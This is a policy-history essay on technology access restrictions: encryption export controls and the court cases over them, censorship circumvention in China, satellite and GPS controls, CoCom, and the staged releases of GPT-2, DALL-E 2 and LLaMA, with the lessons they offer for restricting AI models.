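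The 1996 rules also required Americans to get a licence before giving foreigners technical help to develop encryption abroad. This shows that officials understood the danger of foreign substitutes and tried to keep American expertise from their developers. But the rule could not stop a company from hiring foreign programmers who needed no such help, which is roughly what C2Net and RSA Data Security did.

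By 1998 the bargain was failing. Customers had little reason to want a product that gave someone else access to their keys, and few other governments adopted key recovery. In July EFF cracked a 56-bit DES key, which meant that companies had to promise key recovery to export a cipher that a private group could break. In September the White House dropped that condition and allowed exports of stronger encryption to banks and some other industries.

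The Wassenaar agreement that December partly addressed American companies' complaint that foreign competitors faced looser rules. Members agreed to control most products with keys longer than 56 bits, with a 64-bit limit for mass-market software. But each country still applied the agreement through its own laws, and software in the public domain remained exempt, so a foreign programmer could publish a free encryption program that an American company could not sell.

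The White House announced a much larger change on 16 September 1999, and the rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Under them, companies could export strong encryption to most foreign businesses and individuals after a government review, and Karn could put his disk's contents on the internet.

The government kept much of the control system after the 2000 liberalization. According to Martin, the rules still generally required a licence to export encryption anywhere except Canada. The changes were mostly broad exceptions to that requirement. Companies still had to submit many products for review, report some sales, and get licences for certain sales to foreign governments. The ban on knowingly exporting encryption to countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea also remained.

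People who published encryption source code online had to notify the government and send it a copy or a web address. Bernstein's lawyers objected that nobody had to do this for code on paper. In a 2003 article, Brockmeier warned that violations could bring fines of up to $250,000 or ten years in prison. A reader corrected part of the article, noting that a 2002 clarification let people export public source code and the matching object code without a licence once they had notified the government. Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, used this exception to include encryption in its main collection of software. The government didn't remove the notification requirement for most public source code until 2021.

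### Why the government changed the rules

Foreign availability was a good argument against the controls, but it cannot explain why they ended when they did. Stephen Walker had shown Congress in 1993 that foreign companies sold DES products, and Clinton dismissed that kind of evidence in advance in his 1996 order. Officials knew about the foreign products for more than six years before they freed most American ones for export. Something else must have made them give the argument more weight.

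The National Research Council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, gave critics of the controls support that officials could not easily dismiss as lobbying, because the Defense Department had commissioned it. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually without eliminating them, and making products with 56-bit DES easy to export. It also advised against pushing key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of the keys, on the private sector before people had more experience with it. The government adopted a version of the first recommendation within months but attached the key-recovery condition. The changes of 2000 went much further than the report had proposed, so the report can explain only part of them.

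Commercial pressure grew as more business moved online. Patel observed in 1997 that billions of dollars might be at stake in encryption exports. Industry groups' estimates of future losses ran to tens of billions, but these depended on guesses about how much foreign customers would have bought without the controls. The companies did not need an accurate total to persuade politicians, who could more easily understand the example of a foreign rival, such as Brokat, winning banks that Netscape could not supply.

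Members of Congress introduced several bills to relax the controls, and by 1999 more than half of the House had sponsored one of them, the SAFE Act, but Congress passed none of them. In 1997 some House committees tried to rewrite an earlier version of the SAFE Act to support government access to encryption keys. Still, a president who expects to lose a vote may prefer to change the rules first and keep control of the details. The administration kept reviews and reporting, which is consistent with this but does not prove that Congress forced the change.

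The timing also fits the view that the courts forced the liberalization. The White House announced it four months after Fletcher's ruling. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) had predicted in May that the administration and Congress would rethink the whole policy if the ruling survived, which it called "a huge 'if'".

The ruling suggests that litigation had a more limited effect. Fletcher protected source code as cryptographers used it and expressly left open the status of object code, the form in which Microsoft and Netscape sold their browsers. If officials had only wanted to avoid losing in court, they could have freed public source code and kept the limits on browsers, but they freed most commercial products as well. Litigation is therefore a good explanation for the special treatment of public source code, but commercial pressure better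 explains the end of the 40-bit browser.

In 1996 officials could still hope that key recovery, the government's preferred alternative, would let companies export strong encryption that police and intelligence agencies could read. By 1999 key recovery had failed, and officials had to choose between allowing exports of strong encryption without guaranteed access and keeping controls that cost American companies sales.

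Security agencies also had other ways to get information. The September 1999 package proposed $80 million for an FBI technical centre to help investigators deal with encryption. Documents Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to influence the design of commercial products to make them easier to exploit. This fits Whittaker's suspicion that the agencies accepted the end of the controls because they expected to get the data elsewhere. But the NSA's later activities are weak evidence of what officials thought in 1999, since any agency that lost its export controls would have looked for other methods.

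None of these explanations depends on the controls having made encryption spread faster. Companies had reason to fight the rules even if the only effect was to shift sales to foreign rivals, and Bernstein had reason to sue even if the only effect was to stop him from publishing. The 2000 liberalization is good evidence that controls on widely used software can become too costly to maintain, but not that they made encryption spread faster.

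### Source code, weights and hosted models

EFF argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the encryption controls. How well the old cases support this depends on whether the government restricts the source code for training or running a model, the model's weights, or access to a hosted model. These differ legally as well as technically.

The speech argument is strongest for source code. A researcher who publishes a training program communicates a method in a form that other programmers can read, change and criticise. Junger's case directly supports protecting such code, at least in the four states that the Sixth Circuit covers. A government that required a licence to publish it would also face the objection that succeeded against the encryption rules in Patel's court, unless it set clear standards and short deadlines and let applicants go to court.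 But source code alone does not give anyone a frontier model, so this protection covers the part of AI that matters least for immediate access.

Weights are a harder case. A foreign user needs them to run a model, and they look more like object code, whose status Fletcher left undecided, than like the source code she protected. Her reasoning depended heavily on source code being a language that people read, and nobody can learn how a model works by reading billions of numbers. But researchers study and alter weights with software, and they need to share them so that others can check the results. Fletcher's view that a practical function does not cancel protection also helps the case for publishing weights.

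Scholars disagree about which comparison is better. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told the Commerce Department that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare article that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Whether weights count as protected expression remains an open legal question, which Trevino and Nikolich examine in *Securing the Weights* (2026). A constitutional barrier to controls on published weights may exist, but the encryption cases did not establish one, so Gomes is too confident in treating the protection of code as a "genuine" barrier.

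Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way. The government could also claim that publishing a model with dangerous abilities would cause immediate harm, which it did not claim about Snuffle. It would need good evidence about the specific model, but its case would be stronger for a system that can break into computers without human help than for a student's four-page program.

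Foreign availability could matter more for model weights than it did in Karn's case. If a court applied Martin's test, the government would have to show that limiting American weights would reduce the danger. Comparable Chinese weights on a public website would be a strong argument that it would not. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and a judge who followed Richey would not consider the Chinese weights at all.

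The paper loophole would be useless for a large model. Volunteers scanned about 6,000 pages to export PGP 5.0 lawfully. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so printing it at 1,000 parameters per page would take 2.8 billion pages. Nobody currently needs the loophole, because US export rules generally exempt published software. The administration's voluntary safety review also apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. As in 1999, commercial pressure may protect publication before the courts have to decide whether the Constitution protects it.

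The encryption cases help customers of a hosted model least. A foreign company that uses one receives answers, not code or weights, so cutting off its access does not stop a developer from publishing anything. The company could argue instead that the answers are speech and that people have a right to receive them. Courts have not settled this either. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

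A stronger objection to the June 2026 order is that the export laws may not cover access to a hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that US authorities had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software services as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access is an export. It also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for widely distributed software. That argument seems weaker, because Anthropic's customers could use the models but not obtain copies.

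The Commerce Department relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that deals with emerging technologies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A narrower approach would be to control particular answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a model's output raises different export questions from chips and weights. If a hosted model gave a foreign customer controlled instructions for building a weapon, the government could argue that the instructions were an export even though the weights never left the server. That argument would justify blocking some answers, but not, by itself, cutting off a customer who uses the model for harmless work such as spreadsheets.

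## Blocked access in other technologies

People remember the encryption controls of the 1990s largely because they collapsed. A control that holds produces no scanned books or famous defendants, so few writers cite it as a precedent. Suppose governments restrict 20 technologies, and four of the restrictions fail publicly while the other 16 hold. A critic who knows only about the four failures will conclude that restrictions always fail, even though only a fifth of them did.

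A fair test would start from a list of restrictions and follow each one, regardless of its outcome. Commercial satellites, satellite navigation and the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc cannot replace such a list because, like encryption, they are well-known cases. But their outcomes differ, so they can at least show whether encryption is typical. Studies of internet censorship handle this selection problem better, because researchers can compare people's behaviour just before and after a block, or choose at random who gets access.

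### Losing a service and never having had it

China's Great Firewall stops people on the mainland from reaching many foreign websites. They can bypass it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram.

In a 2018 study of China's block on Instagram, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected 419,279 posts from the weeks before and after the block that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who still posted from the mainland afterwards had to be evading the firewall. The average number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so 53 percent got round the block. One VPN program rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among China's most downloaded iPhone apps.

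Someone who gets a VPN to reach one blocked site can use it to reach all the others, which Hobbs and Roberts call a "gateway effect". On the day China blocked Instagram in 2014, the rate at which people in mainland China opened Twitter accounts rose by more than 600 percent, although the firewall had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000, and pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown were among those that gained most.

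There is good evidence that the block, rather than the Hong Kong protests, caused the rise. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) shows that a crisis can lead people to bypass the firewall without any new block. But the number of new Twitter users barely changed during the first two days of the protests, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, which has no firewall. The block worked against Instagram but backfired by increasing the use of Twitter and Wikipedia.

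*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang 2018, published in the American Economic Review in 2019) stud ­ies what happens when people gain access they never had. In late 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used tools to evade the firewall. They gave about two-thirds of the remaining 1,476, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which recorded the foreign sites each student visited. Some students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then through quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers they could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. In all, 1,372 students completed the final survey.

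Only 55 percent of the students who received access to the evasion tool without encouragement activated it. Ignored messages do not explain the low figure, because 86 percent of those who won a free account on a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Among the unencouraged students who actively used the evasion tool, fewer than 5 percent regularly visited foreign news sites.

Encouragement raised activation of the tool by 14 percentage points. While the quizzes were running, encouraged students who had activated it spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site, up from almost nothing. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and about 23 percent of the encouraged students later paid to keep the tool. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford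 research centre, students newly exposed to foreign news also reported 21.3 percent less trust in the Chinese government. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that the firewall works partly because people underestimate it.

The two results are compatible because Instagram's users had friends, photographs and habits on the site, while the Beijing students had no such attachment to the New York Times. The Instagram users who had received the most likes and comments were the most likely to keep using it. Twitter fits this pattern. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that after five years of blocking, about 0.026 percent of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7 percent in Hong Kong.

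The studies also sampled different kinds of people. Chen and Yang excluded students who had wanted an open internet enough to arrange it already, while everyone in the Instagram sample had chosen to use Instagram. The kind of content mattered too. Most people in both studies wanted useful or amusing services much more than political news. Students who actively used the tool without encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Almost 80 percent of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes.

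Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace, and evasion carries little risk of punishment. China's treatment of Google suggests how a government might avoid these effects. The Chinese government slowed Google's services for years before blocking them outright in 2014, which gave users time to switch to Chinese alternatives.

### Commercial satellites

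The United States classed commercial communications satellites as arms for most of the period after 1976. In 1996 it moved control of them to the more lenient Commerce Department. That same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. The American companies Loral and Hughes allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes of this and an earlier failure, and officials feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by returning satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, which put them back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

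American manufacturers soon blamed ITAR for lost business. Their share of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, fell from 75 percent in 1995–1999 to 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Mowry's trade-magazine column *Common Ground* (2000). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 42 percent in 2002–2006. The aerospace industry's trade association put the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

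The decline looks smaller when measured by launches. In the Air Force study, the American share of geostationary communications satellites launched fell only from 72 percent to 62 percent. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, points out a more serious problem: the industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the fall in revenue share between 1999 and 2001 must therefore have come from satellites ordered before Congress tightened the rules. Mowry's contract figures avoid this delay, but they cover only seven months in a market with few orders. The telecommunications boom then collapsed, bankrupting several American satellite companies for reasons unrelated to export law.

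Hoffner also found that studies blaming ITAR almost always stop at 2008. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 percent, higher than ever, with satellites still on the munitions list. This is the selection problem again, but in the choice of period instead of case. The recovery rules out the claim that the controls permanently destroyed the industry's position, but it does not prove that they were harmless, since the share might have risen further without them.

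The evidence that customers avoided American parts is better. A European Space Agency study of its exposure to ITAR led to a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, being redesigned without American components. According to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites in 2003 from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared American export restrictions. In a survey by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 128 American organisations said that the controls had helped create foreign competitors. These organisations wanted looser rules, so their testimony is weaker evidence than the redesigned star tracker.

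In the Air Force study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR from 2003 to 2006, although officials had denied fewer than 1 percent of licence applications. Customers mostly objected to the wait and the uncertainty. A restriction can therefore push buyers towards other suppliers even when officials deny very few licences.

The best-known substitute was the "ITAR-free" satellite, which the French company Alcatel Space began to advertise in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. The State Department later discovered that the most profitable model had always contained American parts, which several suppliers had provided without the required licences. By 2013 the manufacturer had abandoned the whole line. In 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control, although American companies still could not sell them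 to China.

Other governments also had their own reasons to build satellites. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* notes that Europe, Japan, China and India had all decided to develop national industries. China produced its own large satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. It is unknown whether ITAR led China to build the DFH-4 sooner. The sales figures can't show this, or whether the controls slowed China's missile programme, which was Congress's aim in imposing them. Hoffner recommends research on how far the rules have slowed China.

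### Satellite navigation

The US military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite navigation system, and offers a free signal to civilians everywhere. According to Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, GPS became fully operational in 1995, and European officials worried that Washington could degrade or deny the signal at will. Washington deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000.

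The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed an independent European navigation system at a cost of €2.2 to €2.9 billion. The Commission objected to leaving safety-critical navigation under foreign control, but it also worried about future charges and wanted European companies to share in a market that it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. It also said that GPS performed poorly in cities and in the far north. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* calls independence the chief reason and compares the project to Europe's earlier decision to build Airbus aircraft. That comparison weakens the case that Europe built Galileo because it feared losing access to GPS, since Europe built Airbus aircraft while American airliners were freely on sale.

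Officials may also have exaggerated the danger to protect the budget. SpaceNews reported that the Commission kept raising the threat of a GPS shutdown, perhaps because of Galileo's unstable finances, despite assurances that a complete shutdown was inconceivable. *Galileo* (Gleason 2009), a dissertation on the programme, identifies security, economic and prestige motives but leaves their relative weight open. Fear of losing GPS was clearly one motive, but nobody can say whether Europe would have built Galileo without that fear.

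There is even less evidence that restricted access to GPS led China to build BeiDou, its own satellite navigation system. China launched its first BeiDou test satellite in 2000. A government planning for conflict with the United States would obviously not want to rely on an American military signal, but it might have wanted its own system no matter how generous Washington was. The Soviet Union began developing GLONASS, its equivalent of GPS, in 1976, long before civilians depended on GPS.

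Free access to GPS seems to have slowed Galileo, the European substitute, without preventing it. The European Commission accepted that Galileo would need public money as long as the United States gave away the basic GPS signal, because few customers would pay for something similar. The European Union first approved the programme in 1994, and Gleason described it in 2009 as still many years from operation. A foreign company selling navigation services would have found it much easier to raise money if Washington had switched GPS off.

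The European Commission had thought that building a system jointly with other powers would probably be cheapest. It wanted guarantees against disruption and a full part in controlling the system, but the United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Although GPS was free, Europe wanted a substitute because the service came without a guarantee.

### The Cold War embargo

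CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc began in 1949. The AI policy researchers Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry judged in a ChinaTalk article that it worked, though they also describe its results as mixed. They focus on computers, which the Soviet Union badly wanted but never learned to make well enough to compete abroad. Soviet machines rarely sold even in the rest of the Eastern bloc.

CoCom's export controls leaked. Its 17 members had no treaty, and only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with machine-tool controls that CoCom restricted, and they updated the software until 1984. Norway's trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. The equipment made Soviet submarines quieter and harder for the US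 Navy to find. Smugglers also brought in American computers that helped Soviet engineers design missiles and aircraft.

The Soviet Union then wasted much of what it obtained. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all pursue the same IBM computer, sometimes bidding against one another. This makes CoCom's effect hard to measure. If Soviet ministries used Western computers badly, Soviet computing might have lagged even without CoCom's restrictions.

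The embargo counts against the idea that blocking access generally backfires. It gave Soviet computer makers a protected home market for more than four decades, but they never developed an industry that could compete with the West. Galeev and Sastry report that CoCom had the unintended effect of making the Soviets excel at smuggling and at copying foreign machines. The Soviets still depended on Western technology, which those skills helped them obtain.

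### Conditions for backfire and for lasting delay

| | Commercial satellites | Satellite navigation | CoCom computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted item | Satellites and their parts | GPS, free but open to denial | Computers and other strategic goods |
| Cost of a substitute | High, but European makers already existed | €2.2 to €2.9 billion planned for Galileo | Very high: a whole computer industry |
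| Did allies join? | No | No, they built a rival | Yes, with lapses |
| Time to a substitute | 3 years to the first advertised, 6 to the first launch | More than 14 years after approval | No competitive industry in 45 years |
| Causal evidence | Good for avoidance of US parts, weak for market share | Good for motive, weak for timing | Weak |

Allies' support for the restrictions seems to have mattered most. European companies and governments had the money and engineers to replace American satellites and GPS, and American policy gave them a reason to try. Neither substitute depended on the country Washington most feared. Under CoCom, the countries best able to supply the Soviet Union had agreed not to, and although some of their companies cheated, none could openly build a business on Soviet orders.

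Blocking access also seems more likely to backfire when people lose something they already use, as Instagram's users did, and when they can quickly find a replacement or a way round the block. It is more likely to cause a lasting delay when the people affected never had the product, or when a substitute needs an industry they can't build. These conditions overlapped in the three technologies, so we can't tell from them how much each condition contributed. CoCom, for example, combined willing allies, expensive technology and an inefficient opponent, and any of these might explain its results.

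Export controls on encryption met some of the conditions for failure, since one programmer could write a substitute and the Wassenaar agreement exempted public-domain software. But most foreigners had never had strong American encryption to lose, so they resembled the Beijing students more than Instagram's users. This helps explain why so many kept their 40-bit browsers when they could have downloaded stronger encryption.

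Some features of the AI case favour backfire and others favour delay. The June 2026 order took away models that people were already using, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. Restrictions are most likely to backfire under those conditions. Training costs favour delay until somebody publishes a comparable model, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that these costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year at the leading edge. China is also a more capable opponent than the Soviet Union was, with companies that sell worldwide and, as Galeev and Sastry note, success in recruiting foreign specialists. Chip controls resemble CoCom more than limits on model access do, because they need the help of allied manufacturers.

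A government restricting AI models can still influence some of these conditions. Withholding a new model should provoke less evasion than withdrawing one that people already depend on, although foreign laboratories would still have reason to compete. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access for allied customers, similar to the one Europe wanted for GPS and did not get.

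## Early AI releases from 2019 to 2023: staged access, open copies and a leak

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta limited access to three new AI models, and outsiders soon had the same model or something comparable. OpenAI held back the language model GPT-2 and put a waiting list on the image generator DALL-E 2. Meta gave its LLaMA language models only to approved researchers. All three are long obsolete, but several people who copied or replaced them have explained why.

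### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

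OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and that holding the model back would initially limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss the risks. Because OpenAI aimed to delay the spread, the later copies don't by themselves show that it failed. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to GPT-2, presumably depending on which copy counts. In late May, researchers in Seattle announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. They did not post the largest version, but the lead author sent it to people who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya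 Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, posted a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

The Brown students plainly acted because of the restriction. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they made the copy because OpenAI had not released its largest model, and to show that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could do it. But if OpenAI had published everything in February, everyone would have had the original six months before the copy appeared. As with eBones, the restriction led people to build a substitute but did not make the capability available sooner.

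The students estimated the cost of training their model at about $50,000, but Google let them use its computers for free. Google also supported the Grover and Salesforce projects. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was good marketing for Google's AI chips, because for a while such models were much easier to train on them than on Nvidia's. So competition between chip suppliers helped the copies appear quickly, and Google would have had that motive whatever OpenAI did.

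The best evidence that restricting GPT-2 backfired comes from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into "a myth", and that making something off limits makes it more enticing to people like him. He thought the same mystique put established researchers off. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his June 2019 account of the project, he estimated he had spent about 200 hours on it, again with free computing from Google. He planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

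OpenAI staff spent an hour talking to Leahy without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then used a different argument to persuade him to keep his model private. Shlegeris thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers should get used to respecting one another's caution before somebody built something dangerous. Leahy's model also turned out to be weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode. The restriction provoked Leahy, but his attempt gave the public very little that OpenAI had withheld.

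Leahy also said that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". OpenAI had announced an impressive result, explained the method and published code for the model's structure, but withheld the full trained model, its data and the training code. If it had said nothing, Leahy would have had neither the challenge nor most of the code. His case is therefore better evidence against publicising a withheld model than against withholding in itself.

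Other developers mostly cooperated. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, but none had yet published a full-size version. The start-up Hugging Face said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large and published the code but not the weights, a decision an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. OpenAI thus delayed the release of other developers' models as well as its own. Like the companies that shipped 40-bit software in the 1990s, these developers attracted much less attention than the people who defied the restrictions.

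The effect of the delay is harder to establish. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this was not evidence that any had done so. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so the last stage of the delay withheld only a small improvement. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

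Restricting GPT-2 therefore delayed its spread by roughly half a year compared with immediate publication. The effect on later models is unknown, because nobody knows how many people would have taken up large language models if OpenAI had published GPT-2 without a warning.

The technology soon became easy to reproduce. By 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, later wrote an essay comparing the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

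OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, in 2020 only as a hosted service, and did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. GPT-3 cost far more to train than GPT-2, and outsiders took two years to match its size, compared with six months for GPT-2. The first freely downloadable model as large was BLOOM, which a collaboration of about a thousand researchers trained on a French public supercomputer and released in July 2022. The longer delay fits the view that computing costs affect how soon others match a model more than resentment of a restriction does, though OpenAI had also stopped publishing smaller versions that others could build on.

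### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 turned written descriptions into realistic pictures. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022, and later admitted about 1,000 more people a week from a waiting list. Its content policy prohibited users from making sexual or violent images, among other things.

Stability AI, a start-up, released a rival called Stable Diffusion to researchers that August and to everyone on the 22nd. Anyone could download the weights and run them on a good home computer. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), the research version lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures and toxic content. The public version came with a safety filter and a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public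 Release* explains.

The method behind Stable Diffusion, latent diffusion, was published before DALL-E 2 had a waiting list. Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, with a colleague at the company Runway, released it in December 2021. It generates a compressed version of a picture and then expands it, which takes much less computing power than working on every pixel. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that it had trained the model over the previous month. OpenAI's waiting list might have influenced the decision to train and release Stable Diffusion that summer, but it can't have prompted the invention of latent diffusion.

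The founders didn't blame the waiting list in their statements either. In the announcement, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said he hoped the model would make billions of people more creative. An organiser of LAION, the non-profit group that assembled the training pictures, described its mission as making machine learning accessible to everyone. That October, Mostaque told the New York Times that he trusted the public more than "a centralized, unelected entity". OpenAI could not have met that objection by admitting users faster, because it applies to any company controlling the technology.

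An earlier restriction, on training data, probably did matter. Volunteers at LAION had begun building public collections of captioned pictures in 2021 because OpenAI and others kept their training data private. But LAION also depended on a model that OpenAI had published. It selected suitable pictures using software based on CLIP, which judges how well a caption fits an image. Stability AI also listed DALL-E 2 among the work that had influenced Stable Diffusion.

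OpenAI removed DALL·E's waiting list on 28 September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited better safety filters, though the company had good commercial reasons not to mention a free competitor. OpenAI had already begun admitting people much faster before Stable Diffusion came out, announcing on 20 July in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people within weeks. Stable Diffusion may have led OpenAI to remove the list sooner, but outsiders don't know when it had planned to do so.

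DALL-E 2 had 1.5 million users when the waiting list ended. Five weeks later it had more than 3 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Some of this growth would have happened anyway, but it suggests that many people had waited for the hosted service instead of installing the open model. The waiting list delayed these users by up to six months, but from late August it could not stop anyone with a suitable computer from running the open model.

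OpenAI's limits on access backfired only if Stability AI would have released its model later, or never, had OpenAI admitted everyone in April. This seems unlikely, because OpenAI would still have kept the weights and enforced its content policy, and Mostaque said he opposed central control.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. Meta reported that the second-smallest beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, so people might be able to run a comparable model on their own computers. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence forbade commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

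This was a weak restriction because Meta sent approved applicants their own copies and relied on all of them to keep the files private. A provider of a hosted model has to protect only its own computers. The leak shows how hard it is to keep a file secret after giving it to many people. It is little evidence of how quickly a rival could build a substitute, because whoever posted the link needed no large computer and no knowledge of how to train a model.

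Programmers quickly made the models easier to use. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. They had trained it for less than $600 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, an early case of cheap distillation. Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak it is often attributed to, because Meta had meant academic researchers to have the weights. Without the leak, however, far fewer people could have built on it.

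The licence still had some effect after the files were public. The academic team behind Vicuna, another popular derivative, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original elsewhere. Businesses could not lawfully build products on any of these models, so several groups made substitutes that companies could use. The start-up Together and its partners rebuilt LLaMA's training data from public sources in April, and Berkeley researchers used this to train OpenLLaMA, which they completed in June. Meta's licence prompted these projects, but businesses still got a usable model later than they would have if Meta had allowed commercial use in February.

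On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed commercial use by all but the largest companies. The leak may have encouraged this by showing Meta how much outsiders would improve its models for free. Meta also had a business reason independent of the leak. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in April that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not sell cloud computing, so it gained when the whole industry adopted and improved its tools.

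The restriction on LLaMA was nearly useless against individuals, whom it delayed by about a week, but it delayed law-abiding businesses by several months. There is no direct evidence of what would have happened under other release policies. If Meta had published the weights openly in February, the same tools would probably have appeared at least as fast. If it had offered LLaMA only as a hosted service, outsiders would have had no copies to leak, and hobbyists would have had to keep using weaker open models until somebody released a better one.

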